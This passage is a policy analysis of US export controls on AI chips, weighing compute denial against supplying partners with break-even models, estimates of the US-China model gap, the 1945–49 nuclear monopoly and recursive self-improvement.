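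Partners face a similar problem. Segal warns that politicising relations with AI companies could make other countries distrust American technology, and cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Foreign governments could accept a policy change if they could check the reasons for it. Few of the American reversals of 2025 and 2026 had reasons they could check, so those reversals are poor evidence of how foreign governments would view a real hedge.

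Hedging also depends on the evidence arriving in time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that doubts about superintelligence may be resolved only after geopolitical tensions are beyond repair or someone has built an AI that nobody can control. Sullivan and Feldman's prepared plans would help a government act faster once it recognised that the world had changed, but they would not help one that recognised it too late.

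Finally, a hedge that combines half of each policy can fail whichever view is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer needs 100,000 advanced chips to train a competitive model and could get 300,000 without controls. Controls that stop half of them leave it with 150,000, which is enough to train the model. Controls that stop 80% leave it with 60,000, which is not. The weaker controls would cost American companies sales without preventing the model, although they might still limit how many people could use it. Supply to partners can have a similar problem, because a ministry that only half trusts its supplier may not move any of its records to that supplier's cloud.

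This objection has less force when the two policies apply to different countries. CNAS (2026) expects both export restrictions and export promotion to remain part of American compute policy, and the United States can deny chips to China while supplying Brazil generously. The policies conflict when a partner's chips may end up serving the rival. The Diffusion Rule tried to resolve this conflict by capping chip exports to middle-tier countries. The caps would have kept the largest training clusters out of most of those countries, while still letting each import enough chips for about 24 clusters of the size DeepSeek reported using for V3. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced diversion or mainly sent customers to Huawei.

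## How the indicators combine into a threshold

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to reconsider policy when a different world starts to look most likely. But denying compute can be worthwhile even if the danger it guards against is unlikely, as long as the danger is large enough. Denial can also fail even when the danger is likely, if the rival can quickly replace what it loses. A small model with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine.

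### A break-even model

Suppose a state denies its rival advanced chips for T years, and the rival finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. A constant rate means that a rival still without a substitute is as likely to find one next month as it was last month. The rival needs 1/λ years on average, which is two years if λ is 0.5 and six months if λ is 2.

As in Commey's model, the chance that the rival still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Adding up this chance over the whole period of denial gives the expected delay:

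D = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

Three years of denial buy about 1.55 years of delay if λ is 0.5, but only about 0.50 years if λ is 2.

Denial pays when D times the value of a year's lead exceeds the cost of denial, which includes lost sales, enforcement and partners who turn to other suppliers. Let a year's lead be worth 100 if the superweapon view is right and 5 if it is wrong, and let three years of denial cost 20. If the superweapon view has probability p, a year's lead is worth 5 + 95p on average. Denial therefore pays when:

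D × (5 + 95p) > 20

Denial is justified only if p is above about 8% when the rival is expected to need two years (λ = 0.5), or above about 37% when it is expected to need six months (λ = 2). Two officials who both put p at 20% would therefore disagree about denial if one expected two years and the other six months, even though neither had made a mistake in reasoning.

The same condition gives a limit on λ for each probability.

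| Probability that the superweapon view is right | Highest λ at which denial pays | Average time the rival needs at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | 44 months |
| 10% | 0.61 | 20 months |
| 20% | 1.16 | 10 months |
| 50% | 2.62 | 5 months |
| 100% | 5.00 | 2 months |

If the chance of a superweapon is below about 2%, denial is not worthwhile even against a rival that never finds a substitute, because a three-year lead is then worth less than 20. So the threshold for each indicator depends on the others. For example, an estimate that China needs ten months to replace American chips supports denial if a superweapon is fairly likely, but counts against it if the chance is 5%.

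The threshold also depends on how long denial lasts. If λ is 2, the first year of denial produces 0.43 years of delay, and the next two together add only 0.07. If the cost were spread evenly across the years, one year of denial would be worthwhile once p passed about 11%, compared with 37% for three years. Fast substitution can therefore be a reason to keep denial short rather than to avoid it.

### Where each indicator enters

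Research feedback and military effect set the value of a year's lead. The value of 100 might be too low if AI rapidly improves itself or, even without that feedback, if a year is long enough to threaten a rival's nuclear forces. Brookings, a Washington think tank, made the point about feedback in the title of an article, which says the Trump administration may be right to loosen chip controls if superintelligence isn't imminent.

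Commoditization sets λ, the rate at which an actor obtains a substitute. Commey treats λ as the sum of the rates for each route to a substitute, if the routes are independent. In another invented example, a rival's rates are 0.3 for making its own chips, 0.4 for smuggling them, 0.8 for renting them abroad and 0.5 for stealing or copying models, so λ is 2. Stopping the rentals would cut λ to 1.2, raise the expected delay to about 0.81 years and lower the probability at which denial becomes worthwhile from 37% to 21%. Closing a minor route would achieve much less, even if officials enforced the closure strictly.

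*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety rules. It argues that if an AI advantage lasts months rather than decades, a country gains little by giving up regulation to stay ahead.

The size of the lead determines what denial can preserve. A 50% chance that the rival already has an adequate substitute halves the expected delay and, with λ at 0.5, raises the required probability from 8% to 22%. A state that is behind has no lead to preserve, although denial might still help it catch up.

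Leads are also hard to convert into time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. (Gan calls the copying "diffusion", which here does not mean supplying partners.) Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower's catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. This factor is 1 for a follower that relies only on its own research and about 2 for one that gets four-fifths of its progress from copying (u = 4).

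Gan's main scenario takes its targets from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip limits might, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Halving the rate of copying, as better security might, adds 2.9 months. This doesn't mean security works better than chip controls, because halving growth in capacity is a different kind of cut from halving the rate of copying. In a simpler version with constant speeds, cutting either the follower's own research or its copying by 10% adds about 0.6 months.

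Supplying partners can raise λ, because some chips or rented compute may reach the rival. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected delay falls by 0.30 years. At a 10% chance that the superweapon view is right, the lost delay is worth about 4, so supplying partners makes sense if sales and influence are worth more than that. At a 50% chance, the lost delay is worth about 16. Better checks on partners' customers would reduce the loss, and a partner whose chips never leak would cause none.

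The table sets out what each position needs to be true.

| Indicator | Role in the model | Compute denial | Partner diffusion with looser controls | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | What denial preserves | The leader is ahead, and more compute would keep it ahead | The lead in models is small or hard to use; adoption matters more | The lead will last long enough to gather evidence |
| Research feedback | Value of a year's lead | A few months' lead could grow by itself | Progress meets limits, or organisations absorb it slowly | Feedback is possible, and signs of it will come in time to act |
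| Military effect | Value of a year's lead | A year's lead could be decisive | Rivals and defenders can adapt within the period of the lead | The danger is serious enough to prepare for but not yet certain |
| Commoditization | λ | The rival needs years to replace what it loses | The rival needs months, or would build its own anyway | Officials can measure λ and change policy before it rises too far |

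A reader can accept part of a column without accepting all of it. Someone certain of the superweapon view could support denial even if the rival needed only three months to find a substitute, and a person who rejected that view could still support denial if a year's lead had enough ordinary military value.

The positions also disagree about the downsides of denial. If foreign revenue pays for better models, as the Foundation for American Innovation expects, one downside is a smaller lead later.

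### Commey's model of open-weight release

Withholding a model's weights delays defenders as well as adversaries, a cost that Commey's model includes and the break-even model leaves out.

Commey compares four policies. The developer can keep the model under its own control, give selected defenders early access before publishing it, publish it immediately with safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but casual misusers may be unable to.

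Commey's access inversion result compares how long adversaries and defenders have the capability if the developer withholds the model. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ, so a year of use now counts for more than a year later. A group that finds a substitute at rate λ has λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years of use. This grows with λ, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With ρ at 0.35 and Commey's baseline rates, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for anyone who has the model from the start.

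Access inversion does not show that publishing is better. Suppose that adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After one year, publication would still add slightly more capability to adversaries than to defenders (0.68 against 0.61).

Commey then finds the substitution rate at which publishing becomes better than control, using a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to capability. If the developer withholds the model, the adversary still gets a substitute eventually, so a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted harm it could do happens anyway. Publication adds only the remaining share, which shrinks as λ rises. Publishing overtakes control at:

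λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is the net loss from publishing if the adversary could never find a substitute, divided by the discounted harm the adversary could do with the model from the start. If θ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.35, λ* is about 0.53, so publishing is better if the adversary would take less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, that threshold falls to about nine months.

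Sometimes there is no threshold, because one policy is better regardless of whether or how quickly the adversary finds a substitute. Control is better if θ is 1 or more, perhaps because casual misuse would be severe, and publishing is better if θ is zero or less. An official who asked only how fast China was catching up would miss both cases.

Commey's model also shows when a head start is useful. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ a year, the chance that they finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the developer publishes the model at time τ is:

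μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At Commey's baseline rates, where μ is 2.5, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If μ is 0.5 and the adversary's λ is 4, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise that figure. Similarly, a country's one-year lead in finding software weaknesses helps little if power companies need three years to install the repairs.

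The policy ranking in Commey's full model depends on the input values. At the baseline, early access for defenders ranks first, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs within a reference range, then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges. Control was the best policy in 7.7% of combinations in the narrow range, 18.3% in the reference range and 32.3% in the wide range. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that control is the right policy.

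Casual misuse affected the result more than the adversary's substitution rate did. Control was the best option in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. For the substitution rate, control's share was 25.3% in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute and the harm from attackers whom only publication would enable. A more precise estimate of just one of them might not settle the policy.

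### How the rival might react

Both models fix the rival's substitution rate in advance. Commey lets each group choose how hard to look for a substitute, but no group responds to the others' choices or to how strict the restriction is. In practice, denial can give the rival a reason to look harder for substitutes. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that export restrictions can do immediate damage because buyers cannot quickly approve new suppliers, but that over time the restrictions encourage stockpiling, subsidies and parallel supply chains. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours international limits on advanced chips, accepts that such limits encourage smuggling, domestic chip-making and algorithms that need less compute.

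Some evidence from China fits this. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often developers copied software repositories related to language models in order to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for China-associated repositories and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase is about one extra copy per repository every seven weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. These are associations, and Chinese developers had other reasons to use open models, including the growing number of good ones. Copying a repository also doesn't show that a developer has an adequate substitute for an American chip.

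Denial can still be worthwhile if λ rises. If λ were 0.5 in the first year, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, three years of denial would still produce about 1.27 years of delay, and denial would be worthwhile above a probability of about 11%. The greater harm may come later, as in Huang's warning about Huawei, but only the part of the rival's chip industry that denial caused should count against denial.

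λ can also change for reasons unrelated to policy. One strong open-weight release can give every country a substitute on the same day. In Gan's scenario, the two countries pause development while their compute keeps growing. The follower stays equally far behind, but the time it would need to catch up if it secretly resumed falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.

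The rival's reaction can also change the value of the lead. Sullivan and Feldman think that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. If Beijing took strict controls as a sign that Washington expected a decisive breakthrough, it might spend more on reaching one itself. It might instead turn to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened rivals to do.

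Gan lets each side respond to the other. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a mutual pause. They can sustain a pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating.

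A lead in compute can both strengthen and weaken such an agreement. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Denying it compute could therefore make it easier to respond to cheating in time. But the follower has less to gain from a pause when the leader has better prospects in a race. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the last date at which the pause can hold moves from about month 19 to month 11.

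*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competing AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal progress becomes visible to rivals only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting, because the firm can build a larger lead before its competitor can respond. Between states, the same delay would make a lead harder to measure from published models, so a government could underestimate its rival's progress while deciding whether denying compute still worked.

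## How large and durable a lead must be

The break-even model treats a lead as a single number of years, but analysts measure leads in several ways, and the results can conflict. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a ranking for front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). Five days later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Both findings can be right because they measure different skills.

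### Four ways to state a lead

Analysts most often state a lead in months, meaning how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Exact matches are rare because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 explains that matching the follower's model to the leader's next better one understates the gap, while matching it to the next worse one overstates it. The writer prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each side and measure the distance between them.

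A lead can also be measured as a difference in score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158, a difference of only 5% that took OpenAI more than eight months to achieve. Percentage gaps between countries are just as easy to misread. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Either figure could represent several months of progress.

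The US lead in compute is much larger. Segal put the US share at 75% and China's at 15% for May 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts their combined share at about 90%, which matches Segal's total but does not show whether China's share has grown. These figures may also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A lead in compute does not translate neatly into a lead in models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about sixteen times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only 5 points lower. (Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.)

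Finally, a country can lead in adoption. Chinese models gained many users worldwide after DeepSeek released R1, although every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI has estimated the gap in months between Chinese and American models, and between open-weight and closed models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives the most recent estimate.

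| Estimate | Models compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
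| Ahmed | Chinese and American | November 2026 | up to 9 months |

The comparison of open-weight with closed models overlaps only partly with the comparison of China with the United States. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, but OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Epoch AI put open-weight models three months behind closed ones from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half its average gap between China and the United States over almost the same period. Meta's American open-weight Llama models probably explain part of the difference.

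The measured length of the lead depends partly on the method. In its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which no model was significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This gave a gap of four months, which would grow to six if the open model had to have the higher score. The average gap in points was 8, or about seven months of progress, based on another Epoch AI analysis that found the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI adds that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models.

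CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

The choice of tests affects the measured gap because models reach the top of the easier ones. V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test of moving programs between languages. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick those that made the gap look widest. Still, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that its chart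 shows the gap widening while an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady.

UK AISI found that Chinese models' lag behind American models in cyber capability had narrowed from 6–10 months, for models released in the first nine months of 2025, to 4–7 months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model four months older on 70 short tasks and one almost seven months older in a longer simulated attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro may lag by more than 4–7 months, because it did worse in that attack than a seven-month-old American model that was not at the frontier when released. The institute has only a few such simulations and considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks.

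### The Kimi K3 test

UK AISI also warned that its results might not predict whether open-weight models could match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) provided some evidence on this question.

The testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven. The testers also gave it 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of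 the 41 on average.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary users would get less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark, and the simulated network had no defenders.

The average number of steps may overstate how far behind an attacker using Kimi K3 would be. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but a poorly defended organisation might not.

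### How long a lead must last

A lead matters only if the leader can use it before the rival catches up or finds a defence. Suppose that the leader needs *f* months to put a new capability into use. The rival gets the same capability *L* months after the leader and needs *g* months to put it into use. Alternatively, the rival notices the capability after *n* months and needs another *r* to build a defence. The advantage then lasts for:

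W = min(L + g, n + r) − f

If both sides take equally long to adopt the technology and no defence exists, the leader's advantage lasts *L* months. In that case, slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would delay the advantage without shortening it. Slow adoption shortens the advantage when the rival adopts faster or has time to defend itself. For example, if the leader has an eight-month lead but takes 24 months to adopt the technology, and the rival takes 18, the advantage lasts two months. If the rival could notice and prepare a defence within 20 months, the leader would have no advantage.

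Commey extends the model of open-weight release by distinguishing between having an AI model and being able to use it. Using one as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, requires suitable hardware and staff as well as the file.

Hacking tools take little time to put into use, so a lead of a few months can matter. UK AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Commey's head-start formula gives the chance that defenders finish before the adversary finds a substitute. For defenders who need about five months on average, with a year's head start, that chance is about 45% if the adversary needs four months on average and 58% if it needs seven. Military equipment takes years to build, so a lead of the same length is worth less there unless the leading side keeps it.

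The American lead has lasted in that sense. Chinese models have been behind since at least 2023, but on average they have matched each American advance after about seven months. Such a lead would benefit an army that can install every new model quickly, but not one that needs a particular model to remain exclusive for three years. Sullivan and Feldman argue that even a short lead has defensive value, because the United States would be vulnerable for a while if a rival reached a breakthrough first, even one that was easy to copy.

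Rankings can also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). The American lead would therefore have looked smaller to a government that measured it in July than to one that waited until September. Withheld models add to the uncertainty, since a rival may not know what it needs to defend against.

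### The nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. That 49-month lead was about six times CAISI's estimate of the American lead in AI. It did not stop Moscow from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, supporting the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or blockading West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. Washington also could not use the lead to win Soviet agreement to its plan for international control of atomic energy.

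The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and few aircraft able to drop them, while the Soviet Union had a large army in Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start a nuclear war to preserve their nuclear monopoly. The bomb may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have attacked without it.

From 1944, the United States and Britain also tried to deny other countries the bomb by buying up the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. It found uranium in Eastern Europe and got the bomb's design from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union ended the monopoly with a test the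 next month, and American aircraft detected the radioactive debris within days.

This is strong evidence that even a long lead does not automatically bring political control, and that officials can badly overestimate how long it will last. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because AI might speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs did not help scientists design better bombs. Sullivan and Feldman compare building international trust in an American-led AI order to the task Washington faced in 1945, but expect it to be far harder.

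### How much lead supporters of denial want

Supporters of denial rarely say how large a lead would justify it, or how large a lead would be enough to stop. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted stricter controls how far ahead was far enough, and getting a clear answer from none of them.

| Source | Lead named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
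| Aschenbrenner | One to three years | Decisive military superiority |
| Aschenbrenner | Two years; two months would be too short | Room to delay six months for safety |
| Amodei | No number; "as large as possible" | Room to slow AI development |
| Sullivan and Feldman | No number; even a "narrow" lead | Could be decisive if AI reaches superintelligence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No number | – |
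| BIS, on H200 sales | No number of months; China's computing power must not exceed America's | Protecting US leadership in AI |

Aschenbrenner's figures describe what a lead could achieve, not the minimum lead that would justify denial. Measured leads of seven to nine months are longer than the two months he thought too short for a safety delay, but shorter than the year or more he thought decisive. His example used a quarter of a two-year lead for safety, and the same share of an eight-month lead would be two months.

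Amodei sets no upper limit on the lead, so no measurement could show that it was already sufficient. He links the lead to how far democracies can slow down, since slowing by more than the lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. That could still give a threshold if a government first decided how long a slowdown should be. A government that wanted a six-month pause and a three-month margin for error would need a lead of at least nine months. A rival that copied the leader's models might take longer than that to catch up, as Gan's model shows.

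Qian thinks the reasons for the missing answer are mostly psychological. Many Americans treat China's electricity supply, engineers or open-weight models as signs that it is about to catch up, even though it keeps trailing in evaluations. Without an agreed number for how large a lead is enough, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating AI.

### Whether export controls lengthened the lead

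Ahmed's November article attributes the wider gap to export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. It compares index scores of 65 for the American side and 47 for the Chinese. But the rule limiting rented compute took effect only eight days before the article, so any contribution from export controls probably came from older rules.

The longer record is ambiguous about how controls affected the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI's index data begin in January 2023, three months after the first American controls, so they do not show whether the gap was growing or shrinking beforehand. The gap was 14 months when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, and it has been as short as four months. By December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier. The gap therefore both grew and shrank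 while controls were in force. Without them, it might have closed completely or followed much the same path.

Better evidence comes from the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train V3 in 2024 and 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2 a year later, an increase of about a quarter. The American developer xAI used perhaps 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. A chip shortage would produce this pattern, and Qian considers advanced chips and memory China's main constraint. But DeepSeek produced its 2025 models by updating V3 rather than starting again, which might have been sensible even with plenty of chips. Moonshot also trained the much larger Kimi K3 in 2026.

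Other explanations could account for part of the gap:

- American developers sped up. American private investment in AI rose from more than $109 billion in 2024 to $285.9 billion in the latest Stanford figures, so China could fall behind without slowing down.
- American companies have more staff and pay them more. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. Some of this may be an indirect effect of the controls, since researchers prefer laboratories with enough compute to try new ideas.
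- China's industry for specialised training data is young. Such data matter most in post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Qian cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent only about 5% of their compute on it in early 2024 but would be spending 55% by the end of 2026.
- Chinese developers may depend on distillation. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused them of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. If the accusation is true, better defences against copying could widen the gap without any change in chip policy.

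The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would probably learn more about web development than about hacking.

The controls have probably helped to keep China behind, given how much compute its developers lack, but these figures don't measure by how many months. The November rule is a better test than the earlier controls because it mainly affects companies that rent chips abroad. If it works, those companies should start to fall behind Chinese rivals with their own chips during 2027. If both groups fall behind American developers at the same rate, the cause is more likely to be distillation defences or faster American progress.

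## When automated AI research would justify denial

An American lead of seven to nine months would matter far more if AI sped up the research that produces better AI, because the lead could then grow by itself. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in a July note that people use the term for anything from slight feedback to fully automated research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

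### How the loop sustains itself

Researchers find a better training method, so the same compute produces a more capable model. The developer uses that model for research alongside its staff and finds the next improvement sooner. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers usually take the easy ones first. The cycle speeds up only if the extra research effort outweighs the extra difficulty.

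Economists summarize this balance with a number called the returns to research, or r. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) defines r as the number of times software efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) doubles when research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles once, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and let the first doubling of efficiency take 12 months. If r is 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months,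 and progress keeps slowing. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

People still do much of the research, so a better model adds less than a whole new workforce. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much research effort rises when models improve and by how much models improve when software becomes more efficient. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On these figures, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

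Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true effect may be smaller. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to have grown.

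Fast progress alone does not show that the feedback loop in AI research sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number", similar to the one for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. A company that becomes better at research for reasons other than this feedback can speed up without raising the number. The number can also pass 1, the point at which the loop sustains itself, before anyone notices faster progress.

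### Why limited compute matters for denial

Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If developers can judge new ideas only through large experiments, thousands of extra automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists' estimates of how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments are inconclusive.

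Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In their most extreme example, the available compute limits how much a better algorithm can help, so if a developer's compute stopped growing, its models would eventually stop improving, however good its AI researchers were.

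If compute limits the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, chip controls directly slow a rival's loop. But the same limit slows the leader's loop, which makes a sudden, decisive lead less likely. If compute hardly limits the loop, such a lead is more likely, but a rival could start its own loop with relatively few chips, perhaps after stealing model weights or research secrets. Chip controls would be less effective in this more dangerous case, and Aschenbrenner's advice to secure the laboratories first would be sound.

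Chips would still matter somewhat in that case, because they determine how many AI researchers a country can run. China had a fifth of America's compute in May 2025, according to Segal's figures. If research speed rose in proportion to the number of AI researchers, automated research in China would proceed at a fifth of the American speed. If AI researchers duplicated one another's work, so that doubling their number made research only 41% faster, Chinese research would proceed at about 45% of the American speed. Chip denial is therefore most valuable when compute limits research enough to slow the rival but not enough to stall the leader.

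A self-sustaining loop might also be narrow. AI learns most easily from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such tasks is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. A narrow acceleration could still matter militarily, since a program can check whether a hacking attempt worked, but it would help less with logistics or submarine design. The acceleration might also be brief. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can only double in efficiency.

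Sales can also contribute to the loop by paying for more chips and data. This supports the Foundation for American Innovation's argument for exports, but Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower. An official who expected an acceleration within a year or two would therefore have more reason to keep scarce chips for American research than to sell them abroad.

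### How speed changes a lead

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every four months. The leader's best model is then twice as capable as the rival's. If capability instead doubles every month, the same lead amounts to four doublings, and the leader's model is sixteen times as capable.

The lead in months is the same in both cases. If the rival is also doubling its capability every month, it will match the leader's present model in four months, so the leader has only that long to use its advantage. In that time the leader could break into the rival's networks but not build a missile defence.

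The lead in months grows if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader starts eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated for April 2026, and its research goes twice as fast for a year while the rival's pace stays the same. The leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes one, so the lead grows to 20 months.

Denial is meant to keep the rival from speeding up too, but chip controls can only partly prevent that. Chinese researchers can also use AI assistants, including open-weight models that Epoch AI put about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. So they may get much of the same help a few months later, though with fewer chips for experiments.

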